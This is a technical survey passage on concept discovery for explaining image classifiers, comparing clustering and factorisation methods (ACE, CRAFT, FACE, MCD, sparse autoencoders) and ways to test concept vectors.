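Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), in *CoCoX*, explained predictions by the smallest set of concepts to add or remove, which they call a fault-line. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, extended this work to a dialogue with the user. Their procedure for mining concepts starts from feature maps rather than segments:

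1. Run the training images through the network and take the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. For each class, compute the Grad-CAM weight of every map and keep the maps with the highest weights.
3. Pool the selected maps from all classes and group them by k-means, with outlier removal. Choose K by comparing silhouette scores.
4. Use TCAV to find which clusters matter for which class.

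ACE measures importance only after clustering, whereas this procedure also uses it to choose what to cluster. An asphalt cluster is therefore less likely to form if the channels that respond to asphalt don't raise any class score.

If k-means compares feature maps position by position, it treats two maps as similar when they are active in the same places. Stripes on the left of one photograph and on the right of another could then end up in different clusters. Clustering pooled descriptors instead avoids this risk.

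*Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman, 2023) instead uses position to cluster channels rather than regions. It divides each image into patches, records which patch activates each channel most, and joins these positions into one long vector per channel. Two channels that peak at the same place in image after image probably respond to the same thing. Part of the motivation was that ACE can miss a concept if the chosen images or segments don't contain it.

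Akula and colleagues found 57 concepts for VGG-16 using 80 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. In further experiments, they found 15 for ResNet-50 and 18 for a network whose filters adapt to the image. Selecting the feature maps for VGG-16 took about 17 hours on one graphics card, and clustering them took another 3.

Akula and colleagues filtered the algorithm's output by hand to get the 57 concepts. In a footnote, they say they removed noisy concepts and fault-lines this way because they could find no automatic way to filter them. In their conclusion, they nevertheless describe the method as mining concepts automatically, though it would be more accurate to say that the algorithm produces candidates and people choose among them.

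This weakens the claim of automatic discovery. Akula and colleagues don't report how many concepts they removed, so readers can't tell how often a proposed cluster was usable. The 57 they kept could have come from 60 candidates or 600. Anyone who applies the method to a new classifier has to repeat the selection and may make different choices. The user study also used explanations based on the cleaned set, so it doesn't show how well the unfiltered output would have served participants.

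Cleaning clusters by hand is especially risky in a search for shortcuts, because someone may mistake a cluster the classifier relies on for noise and remove it before anyone has tested it. ConEx, the more recent method, avoids unnamed clusters by starting from a language model's list of attributes, but it can find only properties on that list.

### Gaussian mixtures and density-based clustering

K-means considers only the distance to a centre, so it works best when clusters are round and of similar size. A Gaussian mixture model also fits the shape of each cluster. It describes the data as a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions,

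p(d) = Σₖ λₖ N(d; μₖ, Cₖ),

where λₖ is the weight of cluster k, μₖ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Cₖ describes how far it extends in each direction. Each descriptor gets a probability for every cluster instead of a single label.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, used these mixtures in prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which cluster whole predictions rather than image regions. The vector for each prediction contains every channel's relevance to the class score, calculated with LRP. Each cluster represents a typical way the model arrives at a class. One cluster for "flamingo", for example, contains images of birds standing in water.

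To compare algorithms, Dreyer and colleagues clustered predictions from eight related ImageNet classes, such as members of the cat family, and measured how often a held-out prediction was assigned to a cluster of the correct class. The last row shows results using average activations instead of relevances.

| Vectors and algorithm | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevances, k-means | 55.7% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
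| Relevances, Gaussian mixture | 56.4% | 66.5% | 71.3% |
| Activations, Gaussian mixture | 24.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |

At least on this test, the content of the vectors mattered far more than the clustering algorithm. Using relevances instead of activations gained 25 to 35 percentage points, while replacing k-means with a mixture model gained 1 to 4.

A mixture is more flexible but also requires more data. With 512 channels, each covariance matrix has 131,328 independent entries, but an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues list instability with few data points as a limitation.

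K-means and Gaussian mixtures need the number of clusters in advance, whereas density-based algorithms find it from the data. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a fixed radius and leaves isolated points unassigned. HDBSCAN considers a range of radii and selects clusters that persist across it. Its main setting is the minimum cluster size.

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) chose HDBSCAN because nobody knows beforehand how many concepts a layer represents. They clustered one vector per image, usually the average of each channel over all positions. Before clustering, they divided each channel by its largest absolute value so that channels with larger ranges wouldn't count for more in the distances. They kept the smallest branches of HDBSCAN's cluster tree because the coarser groups were hard to interpret.

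*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algorithm to one neuron at a time, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. It collects the image positions that activate the neuron most strongly and, for each position, records how much every neuron in the previous layer contributed.

Suppose a neuron adds 2 times the stripe activation to 3 times the dot activation. Its output is 6 for a region with a stripe activation of 3 and no dots, and also for a region with a dot activation of 2 and no stripes. But the inputs' contributions are (6, 0) and (0, 6), which clustering separates easily. DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster and divides the incoming weights among them, so that the subunits always add up to the original activation.

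Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the vision transformer DINOv2. They scored each unit from 0 to 100 by how similar the encoder's activations are for the images that activate the unit most. The average score rose from 36 for the original neurons to 65 for the subunits, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Splitting the neurons at random did much worse, so the improvement didn't come just from having more units. When they replaced HDBSCAN with k-means, the average score fell, but a single concept predicted a subunit's activation slightly better.

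### One class at a time or all classes together

The methods also differ in which images they cluster together:

| Method | What it clusters | Scope | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Activations of cut-out segments | One class | 25 before filtering |
| CX-ToM | Feature maps with high Grad-CAM weights | All classes | Chosen by silhouette |
| PCX | Channel relevances of whole predictions | One class | Set by the user |
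| NAPs | Pooled activations of whole images | All inputs | Found by HDBSCAN |
| DUNE | Contributions to one neuron | All inputs | Found by HDBSCAN |

Clustering each class separately protects concepts that only one class has. If 80 equally large classes were pooled, a property found in every zebra image and in no other class would appear in only 1.25% of the images. ACE's frequency rule would discard it unless it had an unusually large number of segments, and giving it a separate centre would reduce the k-means objective only slightly.

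The disadvantage is that each class gets its own set of concepts. "Grass" in the zebra pictures and "grass" in the dog pictures become two clusters with slightly different vectors. A counterfactual from dog to zebra might then remove one grass concept and add the other, even though the grass doesn't need to change. Clustering the two classes together avoids this, as does merging clusters whose vectors are nearly parallel.

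Boubekki and Clemmensen measured how much class information clustering preserves. They ran k-means separately for each class on the activation vectors at individual positions of a ResNet34, without segmenting the images. To classify a new image, they assigned each position to its nearest cluster and chose the class whose clusters occurred most often.

On CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, ten clusters per class from the last block of layers gave an accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding activations from the two preceding blocks made the maps more detailed but reduced accuracy to 52.8%. On STL10, which has ten everyday classes, accuracy was 85.5% with the last block alone and 77.9% with all three, compared with 86.1% for the original network. Clusters from the last block therefore keep most of the class information. But similar accuracy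 doesn't prove that they reproduce the original network's individual decisions, including the mistakes that an engineer often wants to explain.

### Signs of a bad clustering

Duplicate clusters are the easiest fault to see. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high importance. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently or they should form one concept. DUNE also produces duplicates, because it treats each neuron separately and several neurons may respond to the same thing.

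Two concept vectors that point in almost the same direction indicate a duplicate. In an activation edit, adding 2 units of one vector then has nearly the same effect as adding 1 unit of each. The search can divide the change between them in many ways, and the explanation may include "shiny ocean" when any ocean would have nearly the same effect.

The opposite fault is a cluster that holds two concepts. Bäuerle and colleagues produced both faults from the same network by changing only how they pooled the activations. In an early layer of Inception-V3, taking each channel's maximum grouped pictures that had an artificial white background with pictures that just contained white areas. Taking the mean gave three nearly identical clusters of white backgrounds. Using both the mean and the standard deviation, which together distinguish a strong response in a few places from a weak one everywhere,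 put most of the artificial backgrounds into a single cluster.

Too few clusters can also hide a small group inside a large one. In ImageNet's "carton" class, Dreyer and colleagues found pictures of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used cat features as evidence for "carton". These pictures first appeared as outliers and formed their own cluster only when the number of clusters increased.

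One way to check whether a cluster is mixed is to split its strongest examples into two groups and measure how far apart they are. Bağcı and colleagues do this with k-means on image representations from CLIP, a separately trained model. The separation averaged 23 out of 100 for DINOv2's original neurons and 15 for DUNE's subunits.

CLIP played no part in forming the groups, which matters because a score can favour clusters formed from the same features it uses. When Bağcı and colleagues clustered DINOv2's activations directly, the results beat DUNE on the similarity score, which uses those activations, but did worse on the two other main measures. The silhouette has the same weakness because it measures how compact clusters are in the space where k-means formed them. It doesn't show that people would recognise the clusters or that the classifier uses them.

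Background clusters need more care because they may be irrelevant or the most important finding. The asphalt under police vans formed a coherent cluster, but the class score did not depend on it. In a late layer of a ResNet-50, Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of people holding fish. They then checked the training images for "tench", a freshwater fish, and found that almost all of them show a person holding the catch. Both clusters look like context rather than object, so the decision to delete one should depend on whether the class score responds to it, not on appearance alone.

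Finally, clusters can change from one run to the next. Suppose k-means divides the four descriptors from the beginning of this section into three clusters. It can split the striped pair or the dotted pair, and the sum of squared distances is 1 either way. The random starting centres determine which property appears as two concepts. The usual remedy, running k-means many times and keeping the solution with the smallest sum, doesn't resolve a tie.

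The clusters also depend on the images used. Bäuerle and colleagues found a cluster of night scenes in the training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but not in its test set. Larger samples generally produced more and finer clusters.

One can measure stability by repeating the clustering with other seeds or images, pairing each cluster with its closest counterpart in the other run, and averaging the similarity of the pairs. Bağcı and colleagues ran DUNE three times on identical data and got an average similarity of 92%. Dreyer and colleagues varied the data instead and got between 91% and 96% for PCX with five clusters per class, though similarity fell as they added clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether ACE's concepts were coherent and important, but not whether a second run would return the same ones.

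High stability alone is not enough. When Dreyer and colleagues replaced relevances with each channel's maximum activation, stability rose above 99% for all three networks, but only 28% to 40% of held-out predictions fell into a cluster of the correct class.

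## Factorising activations instead of clustering them

K-means gives each region exactly one concept, but a zebra's flank is both striped and furry. If k-means assigns the flank to "stripes", the description omits the fur, so no later edit can remove it. An extra cluster for striped, furry regions would solve this case, but ten concepts can form 45 pairs, each needing its own centre. Factorisation instead describes a region as a weighted sum of concepts.

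### The common form

Let A be a matrix with one region descriptor per row. A factorisation approximates it by the product of two matrices,

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept vector, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one region contains. A region's descriptor a is approximately u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …, where the v's are the rows of W and the u's are the region's coefficients, taken from its row of U. The method looks for the U and W that minimise ‖A − UW‖², the sum of squared differences between the entries of A and UW. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error.

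Signal processing calls this problem dictionary learning. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that concept extraction is a special case of it. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, list the constraints that distinguish the main methods:

| Method | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
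| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One concept per region |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | U and W have no negative entries | Parts that add up |
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | The rows of W are perpendicular to each other | Directions that can count for or against |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U, and few entries per row differ from zero | More concepts than dimensions, few active at once |

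Principal component analysis (PCA), which several of the papers below use, is SVD applied after subtracting the average descriptor.

To illustrate the constraints, suppose a purely striped region has the descriptor (4, 0, 2), a purely furry one has (0, 4, 2), and a new region has (4, 2, 3).

With the two pure descriptors as centres, the region's squared distance is 5 to the striped centre and 21 to the furry one, so k-means assigns it to the striped centre. Its row of U is therefore (1, 0), and its reconstruction is (4, 0, 2), which leaves out the fur.

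NMF with the same two vectors finds a non-negative amount of each. Matching the first number takes 1 unit of stripes, and matching the second takes half a unit of fur. The third number then matches too, since 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The row of U is (1, 0.5) and the error is zero. An edit can now remove the fur by subtracting half of (0, 4, 2).

SVD, fitted to equal numbers of the two pure regions, finds directions proportional to (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The new region is 3 times the first direction plus the second, so SVD also reconstructs it exactly. However, (1, 1, 1) means stripes and fur together, and (1, −1, 0) means stripes in place of fur. Removing the (1, −1, 0) part gives (3, 3, 3), a region with less stripe and more fur than before.

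NMF also has a weakness, because several factorisations may fit the data equally well. If the data contained only the mixed regions (4, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 3), either those two vectors or the pure "stripes" and "fur" vectors would reconstruct them perfectly. The objective therefore provides no basis for choosing "stripes" and "fur" over "mostly stripes" and "mostly fur".

### ICE and CRAFT

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, proposed ICE, which replaces the clustering in ACE with factorisation. For each class, ICE factorises the activation vectors at all positions of the last convolutional layer into U and W. It is "invertible" because multiplying U by W gives approximate activations that the model's head can classify. The difference between the head's output and the original prediction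 measures how much the concepts leave out.

With 5 to 50 concepts per class, PCA preserved ResNet-50's predictions best, NMF came close and k-means did worst. The order changed when people had to understand the concepts. Zhang and colleagues showed 157 participants pictures with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images matched it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

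| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. On ImageNet, people who saw PCA concepts were wrong more often than right, yet they were at least as confident as those who saw NMF concepts. Zhang and colleagues recommended NMF, though several later papers list ICE as a PCA method.

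*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) keeps NMF but builds A from rectangular crops enlarged to the input size. Many classifiers are trained on crops, whereas ACE's grey-filled segments do not resemble the training data. CRAFT also selects images by the model's prediction rather than the true label, so that concepts behind mistakes appear too. For a new image, it keeps W fixed and solves only for the best-fitting non-negative amount of each concept, so every image of the class is described with the same concepts.

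In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow with a shovel often wear ski pants, and the astronaut's suit apparently looked similar enough.

CRAFT can also divide a concept that people find hard to interpret. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the parts. When 73 participants saw a crop and had to choose between the original group and the subgroup, they chose the subgroup about three times out of four. The new vectors belong to the earlier layer, so using them for counterfactuals means cutting the network there, which leaves a more complicated head.

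To test whether the explanations were useful, Fel, Picard and colleagues had participants study them and then predict a classifier's answers on new images. A score of 1 means that participants did only as well as people who had seen no explanations. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, Grad-CAM 1.34 and ACE 1.15. For leaves, CRAFT's 1.15 was barely above the 1.13 of the best saliency maps. For two species of fox, CRAFT scored 0.87, so its explanations may have made people's predictions worse.

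### Taking the head into account

ICE and CRAFT minimise only the reconstruction error, which weights every channel equally, while the head weights channels differently. In the example, suppose the head is linear and the gap between the "zebra" and "dog" scores is the first number minus the second plus the third. The region (4, 2, 3) then has a gap of 5 in favour of zebra. The reconstructions (4.5, 2.5, 3) and (4.5, 1.5, 3) both have a squared error of 0.5, but the first has a gap of 5 and the second a gap of 6. In an image near the decision boundary, a shift of this kind could change the predicted class.

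Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, found that this does happen. They took pictures that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and ran the head on CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train" from the COCO photographs, only 40% kept the right label. Their method, FACE, therefore minimises

½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW)).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's class probabilities on the original and on the reconstructed activations. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and λ sets its weight.

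For MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.40 with CRAFT and 0.22 with FACE. For ResNet-34, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.22. ICE had the lowest reconstruction error for both networks but also the highest divergence, so a close reconstruction does not guarantee a similar prediction. When Bhusal and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance, accuracy fell fastest with FACE, which suggests that its top concepts matter more to the head. The concepts can also differ from what people expect. For "gray hair" in photographs of celebrities, CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was facial features.

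Bhusal and colleagues support the method with a known inequality that limits the total difference in class probabilities to √(2 KL). This guarantee is loose, since a divergence of 0.22 allows a total difference of 0.66, or 33 percentage points for a single class. The penalty compares outputs only before any edit, and outputs that agree there can diverge as soon as the coefficients change, so their claim that the penalty makes the head respond almost linearly to changes in the concepts doesn't follow. FACE works only for convolutional networks so far, and nobody has tested whether people understand its concepts as well as those of plain NMF. The evaluation also used only correctly classified images, although engineers often want counterfactuals for mistakes.

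*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) takes the head into account differently. PCA picks the directions in which activations vary most, even if the class score doesn't depend on them. The paper's variant, PRCA, picks the directions most relevant to the score, as measured by LRP or a similar method. A related method, DRSA, splits the relevant part into several groups of directions. For "basketball" in a VGG16 network, four groups corresponded to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Because the directions are perpendicular and together span the whole space, adding up all the parts returns the original activations exactly.

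### Concepts with several dimensions

All the methods in the table represent a concept by a single direction. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, allow it to occupy a subspace, such as a plane spanned by two directions. Narrow and broad stripes could then be one concept even if their vectors differ. MCD works as follows:

1. Collect activation vectors from many positions and express each as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors in the same subspace tend to use each other.
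2. Cluster the vectors according to who uses whom.
3. Apply PCA within each cluster to find the directions that span its subspace.
4. Put everything perpendicular to all the concepts into one remainder.

Any activation vector then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a remainder. With a linear head, the contributions of these parts and the remainder add up to the class score, apart from a constant. For example, with the same stripes and fur vectors as before, a region with the descriptor (4.5, 2.5, 2) splits into a stripes part (4, 0, 2), a fur part (0, 2, 1) and a remainder (0.5, 0.5, −1). They contribute 6, −1 and −1 to the gap between the zebra and dog scores, which is 4.

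The sum is always correct because the remainder includes whatever the concepts miss. The completeness score is more informative. It measures the share of the squared length of the head's weight vector that lies within the concepts, which is 0.78 in the example. In their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues chose enough concepts to reach 0.5.

They compared methods on ten ImageNet classes by painting over the image regions of the most relevant concepts and measuring how much accuracy fell. When concepts had to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept was removed, because that concept covered almost the whole object. Without that restriction, MCD produced the steepest decline among the methods that found several concepts.

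### Separate directions for detecting and writing

A direction that detects a concept well may work poorly for changing it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* therefore learns two directions for each concept. The decoding direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and the encoding direction is the one along which the network adds the concept to the activations.

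The encoding and decoding directions differ because other features affect the same channels. Suppose stripes raise the first of two channels, so their encoding direction is s = (1, 0), while bright light raises both, along d = (1, 1). A region with 3 units of stripes and 2 of light has activations (5, 2). To measure the stripes without the light, a detector has to subtract the second channel from the first, which gives 3, so its decoding direction is (1, −1). But editing the activations along this direction would also change the lighting, because adding (1, −1) is the same as adding 2 units of stripes and removing 1 unit of light.

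This problem affects every concept bank built from linear classifiers, because the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is a decoding direction. An estimate of the encoding direction is

ŝ = cov(x, z) / var(z),

where x is the activation vector at a position and z is the detector's reading there. The formula measures how each channel changes, on average, as the reading rises. It assumes that the other influences are independent of the concept. If striped animals usually stand in bright light, part of the light direction ends up in ŝ, which is the same confusion as between the cats and their colour in the example from Yeh and colleagues.

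The method clusters activations by direction to find decoding directions, and learns the encoding directions at the same time. A penalty limits each position to a few clusters. Another term in the objective uses the head to favour concepts that influence the prediction. It encourages the predicted class to become uncertain when a change makes the detectors uncertain. On synthetic data the method recovered the true pairs of encoding and decoding directions, and on real networks its concepts often scored better on interpretability than those of PCA and NMF.

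### Sparse autoencoders on vision models

A sparse autoencoder also has separate reading and writing directions. Its encoder computes the coefficients in one pass, typically by multiplying the activations by a matrix and setting negative results to zero, and the rows of W write them back. Training minimises

‖a − uW‖² + λ Σ |uⱼ|,

where the second term pushes most coefficients to zero. Some variants instead keep only the K largest coefficients. With more concepts than dimensions, many combinations of coefficients can produce the same activations, and the penalty favours those with a small total. Unlike NMF, the method accepts negative activations, which transformers produce, and trains on hundreds of millions of vectors.

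In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the image features of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. They named each concept after the closest match to its vector among 20,000 common English words, which gave names such as "striped", "fog" and "asleep". Participants judged the concepts more consistent than CLIP's own neurons, but consistency fell for concepts whose vectors were further from any word. This naming method requires a shared space for images and text, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary classifier.

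In a transformer, a concept's coefficient may also be high at a position unrelated to its meaning. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, trace each coefficient back to the pixels that produced it, which they call its instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF). One concept in a late layer of CLIP was active at seemingly arbitrary patches, but the pixels that produced its coefficients showed three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third. Editing such a concept only at the patches that show it would therefore make little sense.

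Kim, Han and Kwak also compared autoencoders with bisecting k-means, which starts with one cluster and repeatedly splits clusters in two. They used ResNet-50, with eight times as many concepts as channels, and divided the length of the error by the length of the original vector. Bisecting k-means had the smaller error in the first six of the eight layers, with 0.37 against 1.90 in the earliest. The autoencoders did better in the last two, with 0.48 against 0.51 in the final layer.

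This is weaker evidence for clustering than it appears. Reconstructing every vector as zero would give a relative error of exactly 1, and the autoencoders exceeded that in all six earlier layers, so they evidently failed there. The comparison also treated the methods differently. The autoencoder's encoder computed its coefficients in a single pass, while a separate optimisation found the best sparse combination of cluster centres for each vector. Because that combination can contain many centres, the method no longer assigns one concept to each region, as k-means does. In the final layer, about 105 of the 16,384 centres were active at a typical position, compared with about 143 of the autoencoder's concepts. Even sparse combinations like these can contain far too many concepts for a person to read.

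An autoencoder used as a concept bank may also give different concepts if it is trained again. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained several types of autoencoder four times each, with different random seeds. They measured stability much as for clusters, by the average cosine similarity of matched concept vectors. The results below are for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts.

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability | Stable rank |
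|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 86.8 |
| Autoencoder keeping the K largest | 89.5% | 0.54 | 141.6 |
| Semi-NMF (W may be negative) | 67.4% | 0.93 | 5.4 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 5.9 |

Fel, Lubana and colleagues take a stability near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a new run and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't establish that, because it could also be near 0.5 if every concept had a mediocre match. Either way, two engineers could explain the same prediction with different concepts just because they used different seeds.

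Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the average is over 32,000 k-means centres, and the relaxed version lets the concept vector deviate slightly from it. This raised stability to the level of semi-NMF with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The concept vectors also matched the classifiers' class weight vectors better. However, part of the gain in stability may have arisen because the concept vectors shared fewer dominant directions. Their stable rank, which roughly counts these directions, fell from 142 to 6. This makes the vectors easier to pair up between runs but harder to edit separately.

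### Matching the factorisation to the edit

NMF is the most convenient method for removing a concept when the activations are non-negative. A coefficient of zero means that the concept is absent, so an edit can subtract at most the current coefficient. PCA coefficients have no such lower bound. MCD can remove a concept or strengthen one that is already present, but it doesn't determine how to add one that is absent, because a subspace contains many directions. Cluster centres suit coarse replacements, such as exchanging a "grass" region for a "snow" region.

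Adding a concept requires a direction along which the network encodes it. This can be a row of W in NMF or an autoencoder, or a learned encoding direction. A vector from a linear classifier should first be converted with the covariance formula. For transformers, and for explanations that compare many classes, a sparse autoencoder is the practical option, preferably a type that gives similar concepts in repeated runs. ICE, CRAFT and FACE normally factorise one class at a time, so a counterfactual between two classes requires fitting the images of both together, as with clustering.

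Reconstruction error can change the answer to the counterfactual question. The region (4.5, 2.5, 2) from the MCD example has a gap of 4 in favour of zebra. NMF with the stripes and fur vectors reconstructs it as (4, 2, 3), which has a gap of 5. Removing three quarters of the stripes lowers the gap by 4.5 in both cases. The gap for the original activations falls to −0.5, which flips the prediction to dog, while the gap for the reconstruction falls only to 0.5, so the prediction stays zebra.

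The remedy is to change the original activations by the difference in coefficients and leave the remainder in place:

z′ = z + (u′ − u)W.

Here u and u′ are the coefficients before and after the edit. If u′ equals u, then z′ equals z and the prediction is exactly the model's original one. But the remainder can contain traces of the concept that the factorisation missed, so an edit meant to remove stripes may leave some in the activations. The remainder can also contain information that determined the prediction. No counterfactual will show this, because editing the coefficients doesn't change the remainder.

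## Testing the concepts and measuring their importance

Clustering and factorisation produce candidate concepts, each with a vector and a set of example regions. Before using a candidate in a counterfactual, researchers should check that people recognise one property in the examples, that the vector points towards that property, and that the class score depends on it. A candidate can pass one of these tests and fail the others. Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, warned that concepts that make sense to people may not be the ones the model uses, so judging them by eye can lead to confirmation bias.

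### Do people recognise the concept?

The usual test is a matching task. In their study of ConEx, Elisha and colleagues showed 58 people photographs, each with one concept highlighted, and asked which of five candidate concepts from the same class it matched. Ten typical examples illustrated each candidate. The participants saw concepts from three methods, in random order, for five ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50. They chose correctly 72.13% of the time with ConEx, 58.47% with ACE and 34.32% with MCD, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

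Participants found 70% of ConEx's concepts recognisable, compared with 62% of MCD's and 50% of ACE's, though the difference between MCD and ACE was not statistically significant. Evidently, people can find meaning in MCD's examples but still fail to match the concept to a new picture.

ConEx had an advantage in this task because its concepts start as verbal phrases, which nearly guarantees that they are recognisable. The task also doesn't involve the classifier's predictions, so a high score doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept.

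### Fitting a concept vector

Fitting a vector requires activations from examples with the concept, labeled t = +1, and from examples without it, labeled t = −1.

The original method, from Kim and colleagues, uses the weight vector w of a linear classifier that predicts t from the activations z. With ridge regression, for instance, the classifier minimises

Σ (t − w·z − b)² + λ‖w‖².

A simpler method takes the difference between the two groups' average activations, v = μ₊ − μ₋. ConEx does this with 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts.

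Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, reversed the regression. They predict each channel's activation from the label, which gives the pattern-based vector

v = cov(z, t) / var(t).

This is the formula for the encoding direction from the previous section, with a given label in place of the detector's reading. When t is +1 or −1, the formula equals half the difference of the means, so the two methods give the same direction.

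The classifier's vector can point away from the concept's true direction. In the earlier example, stripes raise only the first of two channels and bright light raises both, so a detector subtracts the second channel to cancel the light. If the light and the random noise in each channel vary by the same amount, the best linear classifier points along (2, −1). The difference of the means still points along the true direction, (1, 0), because the light averages out.

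This error can make a concept appear to influence a class score when it doesn't. If the score equals the activation of the second channel, adding stripes has no effect on it. But adding (2, −1) lowers the score by 1, so stripes would appear to count against the class.

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of vector on images where they controlled the concept: skin lesions with an inserted timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and computer-generated birds whose class depends on a single part. They found the true direction by comparing the activations of the same picture with and without the concept. The pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction than the classifiers' vectors at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three data sets, but the classifiers were better at detecting the concept in images. A classifier's vector is therefore a reasonable choice for detecting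 a concept, while the difference of means is preferable for editing one.

The classifier's vector also depends on the scale of the channels, the penalty strength λ and, with few examples, the random seed. Rescaling the channels before fitting narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

Averaging doesn't help if the striped animals usually stand in bright light, because the labels can't separate stripes from brightness. The examples have to be chosen differently. Kim and colleagues fitted "striped" against dotted and meshed textures rather than random photographs, which cancels whatever the textures share. Elisha and colleagues found that ConEx's vectors improved when they excluded negative examples whose average activations resembled those of the target concept, though this took more computation.

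### Does the vector point at the concept?

A quick way to check a concept vector is to sort new images by their cosine similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the three most similar were pinstripes. The vector had apparently captured suits and ties, so it would be misleading to read it as a measure of executive rank.

Another check is to generate images of the concept. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the labels that automatic methods give to single neurons by using each label as a prompt for an image generator and measuring how often the images strongly activated the neuron. For one neuron in ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" looked plausible from the images that activated it most, but only 26% of the images generated from the first label strongly activated it, compared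 with 98% for the second. In ResNet-50, labels from their method averaged 86%, and those from earlier methods averaged between 45% and 58%. Their method skips neurons that respond to nothing in particular, which may explain part of the difference. The same test would work for a concept vector, using the projection onto the vector instead of the neuron's activation.

Vectors also depend on the examples that do not show the concept, which people tend to choose with less care. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) treat the fitted vector as a random quantity whose distribution depends on both sets of examples. They used a simple attack to show that changing the non-concept examples can change the vector substantially. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) showed that subtle changes to the concept examples can also lead to a different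 interpretation of an unmodified image classifier. Because this attack targets the linear classifier that many concept methods share, it works on several of them without modification. Engineers who audit their own models may face no adversary, but a downloaded concept set deserves some suspicion, and an arbitrary choice of non-concept examples can shift the result even without an attack.

Good performance on the final task is weak evidence that concept vectors represent the intended concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that keep a trained encoder, convert its activations into concept scores and feed only those scores to a new classifier. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, vectors for real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors. Random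 vectors work because, with enough of them, the new classifier can reconstruct the original activations from the scores, just as two random measurements can fix a point in a plane.

They then used synthetic drawings whose shape, colour and texture were known. For each set of vectors, they compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that correctly maps true concepts to classes. The rule fails when the concept scores don't measure the concepts they are named after.

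| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, different-looking images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, while the fixed rule fell as low as 4%, compared with 2.8% for guessing. Grounding DINO still got 85% of the concepts right, probably because most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so even a detector that often misses concepts is usually correct.

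The second row shows that random labelling errors do little harm, because they cancel out during fitting. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling model assigns the label "boat" wherever there is water, the fitted vector will represent water.

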